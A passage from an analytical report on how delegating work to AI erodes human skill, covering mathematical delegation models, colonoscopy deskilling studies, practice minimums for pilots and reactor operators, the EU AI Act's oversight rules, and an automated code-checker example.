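The square brackets contain the person's expected loss minus the AI's. Delegation rises when the AI's expected loss is smaller and falls when the person's is. The constant k sets how quickly delegation responds, and the factor p(1 − p) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

### The human share that keeps a skill

If delegation stays fixed, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

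s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Dp).

The starting level makes no difference, as long as it is above zero. A reviewer who delegates 80 percent of her tasks ends up with a skill of 0.11 if D is 2, and 0.71 if D is 0.1. Writing h for the human share, 1 − p, and rearranging gives the share that holds skill at s:

h = Ds / (1 − s + Ds).

| Decay strength D | Share needed for skill 0.5 | Share needed for skill 0.9 | Skill kept with a 2% share |
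|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 95% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 0.67 |

Huang and Vishnoi use D = 2 in their illustrations, and at that value a reviewer has to do almost all the work herself to stay highly skilled. The 2 percent minimum that let the insurance office measure its reviewers would preserve very little skill unless D were around 0.01 or lower.

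Like any practice minimum, this share applies to each person's work, so it can differ from the office's human share. Suppose 20 reviewers each decided 50 claims a week before the office bought its model, and people now decide 200 of the 1,000 weekly claims. If the office keeps four reviewers, each still decides 50 claims and gets the same practice. If it keeps all 20, each decides ten, so h is 20 percent.

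Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar skill equation, but with a forgetting term that weakens less as skill falls. Leaving out a small allowance for relearning from scratch, their equation gives

h = D / (1 − s + D),

where D is now the rate of forgetting divided by the rate of learning. For a skill of 0.9, this gives 95 percent at D = 2 and 50 percent at D = 0.1, almost the same as before. The two versions disagree about small shares. With D = 0.1 and a human share of 5 percent, Huang and Vishnoi's equation leaves a skill of 0.34, while in Park and colleagues' version skill falls almost to zero.

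### Two end states

Huang and Vishnoi prove that when delegation responds to performance, the system has two stable end states. The person ends up either with a skill of 1, delegating nothing, or with a skill of 0, delegating everything. The outcome depends on the starting point.

Between them lies a balance point, where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI and learning cancels forgetting:

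s = a and p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Da).

With an AI skill of 0.5 and D = 2, this point is at a human skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third. It is a saddle, meaning that most small disturbances lead away from it. The boundary between starting points that lead to full skill and those that lead to none runs through it. People who start with less skill can delegate less without ending up with none. At a skill of 0.4 and with k = 3, the paper's approximate formula puts the boundary at about 24 percent delegation.

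The table follows two people who start on either side of it, with figures calculated from the equations. The time units are arbitrary.

| Time | Starts with 30% delegation | Starts with 20% delegation | Never uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | skill 0.40, delegation 30% | skill 0.40, delegation 20% | skill 0.40 |
| 2 | skill 0.43, delegation 41% | skill 0.50, delegation 25% | skill 0.63 |
| 5 | skill 0.35, delegation 65% | skill 0.58, delegation 19% | skill 0.80 |
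| 10 | skill 0.11, delegation over 99% | skill 0.76, delegation 3% | skill 0.89 |

At first, both AI users improve and delegate more. The one who started at 20 percent catches up with the AI at about time 2 and delegates less from then on. The other never catches up. Her skill peaks at 0.43, and by then she delegates so much that she forgets faster than she learns. In a deferral system, a few unlucky early mistakes could cause such a difference between two equally skilled reviewers.

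She could still relearn the work. If she stopped delegating at time 10, her skill would return to 0.5 in about three time units. She stays in the low-skill state because each comparison between her and the AI now correctly favours the AI. More accurate measurement would therefore not bring her back, though it would bring back the good reviewer whom the office dropped after ten claims.

The boundary also depends on k, the speed of the rule. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a larger k lowers the boundary for people less skilled than the AI but not for those who are more skilled. At a skill of 0.4, the boundary is at roughly 31 percent delegation when k is 0.5 and 24 percent when k is 3. A deferral system that reacts slowly therefore gives a beginner more time to catch up.

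### Why better AI can make skill loss more likely

If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the boundary between recovery and skill loss for a person with a skill of 0.4 falls from about 24 percent delegation to about 10 percent. The person who started at 20 percent and recovered would now lose her skill. Delegation keeps rising until her skill exceeds the AI's, so with a better AI she has more skill to gain while her practice keeps shrinking. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for any starting point with some delegation, a sufficiently skilled but imperfect AI will cause the person to lose skill.

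Better AI makes skill loss more likely, but it also makes the low-skill state less harmful to everyday results, as long as the AI keeps working. With full delegation, the expected loss per task is (1 − a)², where a is the AI's skill. This is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only 0.01 when a is 0.9.

With a better AI, the decline in a person's skill can also stay hidden for longer. The person who starts by delegating 30 percent of her work has an average loss of 0.327 across her own work and the AI's, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. In the default example, this advantage lasts about a quarter of a time unit, because practice would have quickly improved her own work. If the AI's skill is 0.9, the advantage lasts about 11 time units. At time 10, her results with the AI are still better than they would have been alone, although her skill has fallen from 0.4 to below 0.1, when without the AI it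 would have risen to 0.89.

The paper proves that the advantage always ends by the time the same person, working alone, would have overtaken the AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) mentions a high-stakes workplace where early gains similarly hid a decline in expert judgement.

### Changing the rule

One remedy is to count each AI decision as slightly worse than it is. Adding 0.09 to the loss of an AI with skill 0.6 makes the delegation rule treat the AI as if its skill were 0.5, so the person who started at 20 percent recovers again. This is the reverse of adding the price of a reviewer's time to her chance of error.

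Another option is to make delegation fall faster when the person outperforms the AI than it rises when the AI outperforms the person. Huang and Vishnoi found that doubling the speed of reductions enlarges the range of starting conditions that lead to full skill. Only people who start out more skilled than the AI benefit, though, because the rule is unchanged for everyone else.

Another version of the model includes a teacher who penalises AI-generated work when she detects it. The penalty raises the loss on detected work from (1 − a)² to 1 − a, and it shrinks to zero as the AI approaches perfection. This version suits homework better than an office that installed the AI itself.

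Huang and Vishnoi do not analyse a minimum human share, but their equations imply what it would do. Since delegation can't exceed one minus the minimum, skill can't settle at zero. With D = 2, a 20 percent minimum would leave a person at a skill of 0.11. To eliminate the low-skill state altogether, the minimum has to keep her more skilled than the AI, which requires

minimum human share > Da / (1 − a + Da).

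This is the earlier formula with the AI's skill in place of the target skill. For an AI skill of 0.5, the minimum has to exceed 67 percent if D is 2, but only 9 percent if D is 0.1. If the minimum is above that level, even a person who has lost most of her skill will eventually overtake the AI and get more work back. For an AI skill of 0.9, the minimum has to exceed 95 percent if D is 2 and 47 percent if D is 0.1.

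### Variations on the equations

The paper tests several other versions of the model, mostly by simulation. The two end states still appear when the model uses a different loss formula, two separate skills or random noise in the delegation rule.

An AI whose quality varies from task to task behaves like a steady one with the same average loss. For example, an AI with a skill of 1 on half the tasks and 0.4 on the rest has an average skill of 0.7. But its average loss is 0.18, the same as that of a steady AI with a skill of 0.58. Occasional bad results count heavily because the loss is squared.

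Delegation can also teach people something if they study the AI's answers. If β is the strength of this learning, skill under full delegation settles at

βa / (β + D)

instead of zero. When β equals D, the person keeps half the AI's skill. In this version, AI answers also pull down people who are better than the AI, as if they were learning its mistakes.

The AI's results may instead depend on how well the person guides it. A skilled person then improves the AI's work along with her own, which narrows the performance gap that drives delegation. If the AI's performance depends entirely on her skill, the gap is always zero and the loop disappears.

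### When the AI is better than any human

In all these versions, a person who keeps practising approaches a skill of 1, so she eventually beats any imperfect AI. The argument that AI assistance leads to worse long-run results depends heavily on this assumption. In a job where the best people reach only 0.9 and the AI's skill is 0.95, people would never catch up.

Setting a to 1 in the original equations has the same effect. The delegation rule then compares (1 − s)² with zero, so delegation rises from any starting point above zero. Only the low-skill end state remains stable. In three related models, skilled independent work stops being a stable outcome once AI matches the best human work. The models come from Park and colleagues, *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), and *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility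 of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026).

The high-skill state may end sooner if chance plays a role. In Park and colleagues' simulations of many individuals, average human capability was 0.59 when the AI's capability was 0.85, and 0.16 when it was 0.90. Random variation had pushed people over the boundary even though the high-skill state was still stable in the underlying equations.

If the AI really is better than any human, accuracy alone justifies giving it all the work. The formula for keeping a skill still applies, because it does not depend on the AI's skill, and practice can still be worthwhile so that people can do the work when the AI breaks down.

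Suppose the AI makes no mistakes but sometimes breaks down, and D is 0.1. To keep their skill at 0.8, people must do 29 percent of the tasks. Their expected loss on each of those tasks is 0.04, whereas the AI's would be zero, so the average loss over all tasks is about 0.011. During a breakdown, they would have an expected loss of 0.04 on every task, compared with 1 for people with no skill. Over a year, the practice would prevent as much loss as it causes if the AI were down for a little over four days.

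### When the software misjudges the person

The delegation equation uses the person's true skill, but a real system has only an estimate. If the software underestimates everyone's skill by 0.1, delegation rises until a person's true skill is 0.1 above the AI's. With an AI skill of 0.5, the person who started at 20 percent delegation must reach 0.6 before she is given more work. As in the example with the better AI, she doesn't reach the required level and loses her skill. If the AI's skill is 0.9 or higher, the same error removes the high-skill end state, because even a perfect performer would not be rated above the AI.

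Huang and Vishnoi test a similar error, in which people misjudge the AI, and find that overestimating it enlarges the region that ends in skill loss. They also add random noise to the delegation rule's comparison between the person and the AI, but the comparison does not become less reliable as she does fewer tasks, so this test leaves out the loss of evidence. The hot stove effect would therefore make the loop stronger than it is in their equations.

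People who choose for themselves how much to delegate can also be wrong. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people's scores on logic problems improved with ChatGPT's help, but they overestimated how well they had done.

### Relearning in a group

D combines the speed of forgetting and the speed of relearning, which an office might be able to change separately. Lambiotte separates them in a model of many people who copy colleagues with better results. The value of independent work equals the person's skill, which is 1 for an expert. AI-assisted work has the same value, b, for everyone.

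In the basic version, a population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI, a few people who stop using it can lead the others to stop too, but only if b is low enough. These few start with almost no skill and have to relearn enough to be worth copying before they give up. With Lambiotte's default speed of relearning, b has to be below 0.32. Doubling that speed raises the limit to 0.49, but changing the speed of forgetting does not affect it.

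The faster people forget the skill, the less adoption it takes to tip the group into dependence. At b = 0.6, the tipping point is 71 percent adoption when forgetting is slow and 48 percent when it is four times as fast. Slower forgetting would therefore make a group less likely to become dependent, and training people who return to independent work would make it easier for a dependent group to recover.

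A temporary advantage can also have permanent effects. Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then lowered it. Every simulated group returned to independent work when the increase lasted 15 time units, but every group stayed with AI when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 time units are about four months.

The outcome also depends on who has the skill at the start, not just on the group's average. In one set of simulations, 70 percent of people initially used AI and the average skill was 0.6. The groups returned to independent work when people working without AI had most of the skill, but adopted AI completely when AI users had most of it. This happened because AI users lose their skill before they can use it, and colleagues copy independent workers only if their results are good.

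Lock-in can also be weaker than averages suggest. Frigerio and colleagues first assumed that people working alone had only the average skill of the whole population. Both end states were then stable for AI values from 0.33 to 0.92, where the best human work is worth 1. When the model instead tracked each person's skill separately, and skills changed about as fast as people switched between AI and independent work, the range narrowed to between 0.79 and 0.96. Those who kept working alone stayed skilled, so independent work remained attractive. The population could then split into experts and people who depended on AI.

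### The missing measurement

Nobody has measured D for real work. Frigerio and colleagues cite research suggesting that people lose half of an unused cognitive skill within weeks to months. D also depends on how quickly people learn, so this half-life alone does not determine it.

Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates in four fields, including medicine and aviation, but they fitted each rate to a single observation. A suitable rate can match any such observation, so a good fit doesn't test the equation. They also fitted learning and forgetting rates to the mathematics scores of 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The two rates imply a D of about 0.3, but uncertainty in the learning rate alone allows values from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even if internet use did cause the changes in scores, we could infer little from the estimate about an experienced claims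 reviewer.

Surveys can't supply the number either. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a survey that questioned knowledge workers twice. Heavier AI use was associated with greater dependence, and greater dependence with more skill loss. But the workers reported the skill loss themselves and took no tests.

Huang and Vishnoi explain how an experiment could estimate D. Researchers would record how much each person delegates over time and regularly assign them random tasks to do without AI. The tasks are chosen at random because people may otherwise keep the ones they find easiest. In the paper's made-up example, delegation rises from 20 to 38 percent over four periods while skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60, which gives a D of about 2.4.

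After estimating D, k and the AI's skill, the researchers could draw the boundary and check whether people on either side of it move apart as predicted. A little extra practice early on should change where some people near the boundary end up, and a more capable AI should lower the boundary. If early delegation made no difference to the later skill of people who started equally skilled, that would count against the model. An insurance office that already gives its reviewers random claims to decide unaided could collect much of this data.

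## Colonoscopy, flying and reactor control: lost practice and rules that require it

According to Gan and Gan's summary, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions, even though the organisation still depends on those operators when something goes wrong.

Researchers have since compared how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI before and after they start using it. Aviation and nuclear power have rules that require recent practice. These three cases bear only on the link between practice and skill, because none of them involves software that routes work according to measured human accuracy. A doctor does not get fewer patients because their detection rate falls, and an autopilot does not take over because a pilot has recently performed poorly.

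### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the large bowel. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and removing them prevents it. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. If a doctor examines 100 patients and finds one adenoma in 20 of them and three in another five, the rate is 25 percent. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. But the rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed. It also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas.

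*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that installed AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. The centres were in a trial that randomly switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, when the doctors were getting used to the software.

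The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4 percent) before AI was installed and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The table shows the rates at each centre, with the later figures calculated from the published totals.

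| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three anyway. That could explain why the rate fell more at Centre 3 than at Centre 2, but it is a poor explanation for the fall across the four centres combined.

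The result also depends heavily on a few people. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for roughly two thirds of the overall fall.

The doctors found 0.063 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy, about the same as the 0.062 they found before. But these adenomas are so rare that a study of this size could have missed a large change.

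### Did the doctors lose skill?

Patients in the later period were slightly younger than those in the earlier one, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the doctors began using AI, compared with 30 percent lower without the adjustment. They could not fully adjust for differences in why patients needed a colonoscopy, because the reason was unknown for 37 percent of them.

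The doctors' workload changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the count did. But the patients from the waiting lists may have differed from the earlier ones.

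The results on days with AI are another reason for doubt. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 colonoscopies, below the 28.4 percent they had achieved before they had any AI, although this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In their own data, the rate was only 2.9 points higher on days with AI than on days without it. A change in patients or workload would lower detection on both kinds of days, as would a general decline in the doctors' attention if the software made up for only part of it.

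Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI. If using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, then some of the benefit measured in a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will be the software making up for a decline it caused.

Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors averaged 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the later period, compared with 42 in the earlier one. They also kept handling the instrument and watching the screen when the AI was on. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

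Budzyń and colleagues similarly assume that doctors came to rely too much on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. In an experiment they cite, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. If habit is the cause, requiring a minimum amount of practice without AI might not help much, since these doctors already worked without it almost half the time.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation, in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor with reliable AI may spend less effort scanning every image for polyps and more on making sure the camera shows the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.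 They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply published alongside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. They used this measure instead of adenoma detection, which requires a laboratory to examine the tissue.

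| Phase | Seven less experienced doctors | Six experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After removal of AI | 36.3% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The estimate for the experienced doctors is still compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2.

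Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may have disappeared after they stopped. The experienced doctors performed an average of 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If they had recovered during the first 20 or 30, the average for the whole phase would hardly show the loss.

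The Norwegian trial may also have been a weak test of dependence on AI. The software did not improve the experienced doctors' results while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Doctors who ignore the software have little reason to become dependent on it. The trial's measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, which would fit their unchanged detection rate for advanced ones, a similar loss in Norway could have gone unnoticed.

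A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the explanation based on timing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, so its doctors, like the Polish ones, worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023. Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25 percent maintained high rates in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

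But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team suggests that skills learned with AI may have carried over to work without it. The team also writes that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow a firm conclusion.

Reviewers of this research have been similarly cautious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the colonoscopy studies as inconsistent.

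There is stronger evidence that AI helps while it is available. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Under a randomised plan, 42 facilities received the software and 97 did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. The researchers did not test the doctors without AI, and the first author, Jason Dominitz, treats deskilling as an open question.

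Using AI could still be worthwhile even if it eroded unaided skill. Suppose the share of patients in whom a clinic found adenomas rose by 4.9 percentage points with the software on, the difference between the two groups of veterans' hospitals, and fell by 6 points with it off, as in Poland. The clinic would still find adenomas in more patients overall if the software was off for less than 45 percent of colonoscopies. The two figures come from very different clinics, so this is only an illustration.

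### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimates that automation is in use for 90 percent of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Pilots fly by hand mainly during takeoff, the first part of the climb and landing.

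In January 2013, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when appropriate, for example when the workload was low, and to keep the autopilot for busy periods and airspace that requires its precision. The alert did not set a minimum amount of manual flying.

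A simulator study cited by Gan and Gan, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), found that pilots who relied on automation retained their control of the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. FAA guidance on the study gives navigation and recognising failures as examples of skills that erode quickly without practice. A pilot might therefore still steer well but be slow to notice that an instrument has failed. This is worrying for jobs such as reviewing insurance claims, which are almost entirely cognitive.

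Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan describe a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots manually flew a precision approach, which is a landing approach along an exact path. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school, as one would expect from Huang and Vishnoi's equations.

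The study of 126 pilots does not prove that practice caused the better performance, because pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. The researchers chose the pilots at random, which made the sample more representative, but did not randomly assign them different amounts of practice.

The 2016 audit describes a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that scored pilots' manual flying on a five-point scale, where a 4 met the FAA's standards. The average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. The study attributed the low scores partly to declining manual skills, but a single set of scores cannot show whether the same pilots had once done better.

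### Nobody at the regulator was counting

Three years after the FAA issued an alert advising more manual flying, the auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. They found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether airlines had given them more opportunities to do so since the alert. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its advice had changed anything, though individual airlines may have known more about their own pilots.

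This gap also makes it harder to find out how much practice pilots need. A simulator test can measure how well they fly without automation, but someone has to record how much they practise this during ordinary flights.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, an article in the aviation trade press, reports on a survey of 23 airlines around the world. Seven of them admitted that they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand.

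The FAA gave more detailed advice in its alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It said airlines should encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, including an entire departure and arrival at least periodically. The captain should decide each time, taking into account the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advised airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them.

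Leaving the decision to captains is safer in one respect, because no pilot has a reason to switch off the autopilot in a storm to meet a quota. But it also lets pilots who have lost confidence avoid manual flying, and they may need the practice most. A quota that pilots could meet in a simulator would avoid both problems if the practice carried over to real flights. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, but they caution that simulated exercises may not reproduce the full range of cases in routine work.

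### Exact minimums for pilots and reactor operators

US regulations do set exact minimums for some kinds of practice. Gan and Gan describe two of them.

An airline pilot may serve on a type of aircraft only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the preceding 90 days.

The operator of a nuclear reactor has to meet a longer list of requirements:

- To keep an active licence, the operator must perform the job on at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter.
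- An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the job under supervision before resuming normal work.
- Every licensed operator must pass an operating test each year.
- Operators must also practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where needed.

The minimum of seven 8-hour shifts a quarter is 56 hours, about 11 percent of the 520 hours that a full-time employee works at 40 hours a week. For an insurance reviewer who would normally decide 50 claims a week, the same proportion would be five or six claims a week.

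The two rules also measure time differently. The pilot's 90 days are counted back from each flight, so someone who made three landings on one day has to fly again within about three months. The operator's quarters are fixed, so someone who worked the first seven days of January and the last seven days of June would meet the minimum in both quarters despite a gap of almost 24 weeks. An insurance office that wanted to prevent long breaks would do better to copy the pilots' rule.

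### What each part of the rules does

Requiring a certain number of shifts or landings ensures that people have done the job recently, but not that they did it well or handled anything difficult. The pilots' rule is especially narrow because three landings give practice in controlling the aircraft but may give little in navigating without automation or recognising a failure, the skills that faded faster in the simulator study.

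The annual test checks performance directly, so it can identify a reactor operator who has worked all the required shifts and still got worse, though perhaps not until months later. Practising abnormal events prepares operators for situations they may never meet on an ordinary shift. The equivalent at the insurance office would be to have reviewers decide, without the model, a set of old claims involving rare kinds of fraud.

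Operators who have missed the minimum return under supervision, and during those 40 hours a colleague can catch their mistakes while they get back into practice. The good reviewer whom the insurance office dropped after ten claims had no such way to return. The office could let her decide 50 more claims while a colleague checked each one, and then return her to ordinary work if her record was good enough. The main drawback would be the time the colleague spent checking.

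A practice minimum could make lock-in worse if people who fall below it have no way to requalify. The rules for pilots and reactor operators bar people who have practiced too little, whereas the minimum human share in a deferral system guarantees people some work. Suppose the insurance office required reviewers to decide at least five claims a week, but its software sent one of them only three. If the office then barred her for lack of practice, she would get no claims at all. An office that sets a practice minimum therefore has to make sure reviewers get enough claims to meet it, whether from its software or from someone else.

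### Are these amounts enough?

The evidence that Gan and Gan review does not show that three landings or seven shifts are enough to maintain a skill. They conclude that it does not establish how a change in practice affects later performance without automation, or how long retraining takes to restore that performance. The FAA's warning against quotas without scientific evidence also suggests that the agency did not have a well-supported number for manual flying hours.

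A single number is unlikely to suit every job. Research cited by Gan and Gan found that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. Retention also depended on the original training, refresher courses and the complexity of the task. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, doing 11 percent of the work would maintain a skill of 0.55 if the decay strength were 0.1, but only 0.06 if it were 2. The right number therefore depends heavily on the decay strength, which nobody has measured, though the equations were not designed for reactor operators.

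A good safety record does not show that operators get enough practice either. If automation rarely fails, pilots or operators could lose much of their skill before an accident revealed it. An airline could get better evidence by randomly assigning pilots to fly three, six or twelve approaches by hand every 90 days and testing them all in a simulator a year later. If the pilots who flew three approaches did as well as those who flew twelve, three would probably be enough to maintain the skills tested.

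### The EU AI Act

Gan and Gan discuss two provisions of the European Union's AI Act on high-risk AI systems, a legal category with stricter requirements. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

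Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the rules on high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them.

Neither article sets a minimum amount of practice for people who oversee AI systems, even for someone who has not decided a case unaided for a year. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage if an automated component were unavailable. By contrast, a reactor operator who works only four 8-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming the job.

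This flexibility is partly justified, because the Act covers many kinds of work and no single number of cases would suit them all. But the Act could require organisations to test their overseers regularly without the AI, and let each organisation decide how much practice its staff need to pass. The tests would also have to include cases in which the AI is running but gives a wrong answer, because a person who does well alone may still accept the AI's mistakes. Gan and Gan cite research in which neither training nor instructions prevented this, even among experts.

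## Software review: better automated checks and weaker human reserves

Reactor operators practise because a regulator requires it. Most organisations decide for themselves how much their staff practise, and Gan and Gan present a model in which a well-run organisation may choose very little practice. Their example is a software team that reviews changes to an important service with the help of an automated checker, which scans the code for errors. Sooner or later the checker will go offline, or the software will change in a way it can't analyse. Work can continue when this happens, since code can compile even if the checker has failed. Under the team's policy, experienced staff will then review the changes unaided, but this protects the service only if they can still find the errors.

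### Why a better checker makes skill less valuable

In the model, reviewers draw on three independent sources of evidence: basic tests that anyone could run, their own skill and the checker's results. Each source adds to the square of d′, the same measure of how well people tell two types of case apart as in the galaxy experiment:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker.

The team accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound changes. The baseline is 0.25 units of evidence, which on its own lets people detect 12.6 percent of errors. As detection approaches 100 percent, each further unit of evidence improves it less. With no checker, raising human skill from 1 to 2 increases detection by 14 percentage points. The same improvement adds 9 points with the paper's weakest checker and 0.2 points with its best.

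Gan and Gan then calculate how much skill a team would keep if it weighed the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors. In their example, skill fades by 15 percent per period, and the checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time, for about eight periods at a stretch.

| Checker | Skill kept | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | One period later | Ten periods later |
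|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with illustrative parameters, not from measurements of a real team. They show the worst moment, when the checker fails after a long period of normal service. By then, the team with the best checker has given up routine practice and does only a little training. It starts to rebuild at once, so it nearly catches up within ten periods.

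The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors, but they still choose to keep little in reserve. Over the long run, counting both good and bad periods, the team with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the team with the weakest. When the checkers fail, the team with the best one misses more errors (41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent), but failures are infrequent enough for the better checker to be worth having. This calculation assumes that errors are equally common at all times. If one update both disables the checker and introduces bugs, a team that planned on equal rates will have too small a reserve.

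Managers who bear only part of the harm maintain even less human skill. With the middle checker, a team that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, the team detects 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent.

The value of human skill depends on how long the checker's failures last as well as how often they occur. If the checker is down 20 percent of the time and each period is independent of the last, a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 in the model's units of cost, whether or not the checker is working today. If the checker is down just as much but failures tend to persist, that unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed, so managers have less reason to invest in skill before a failure begins.

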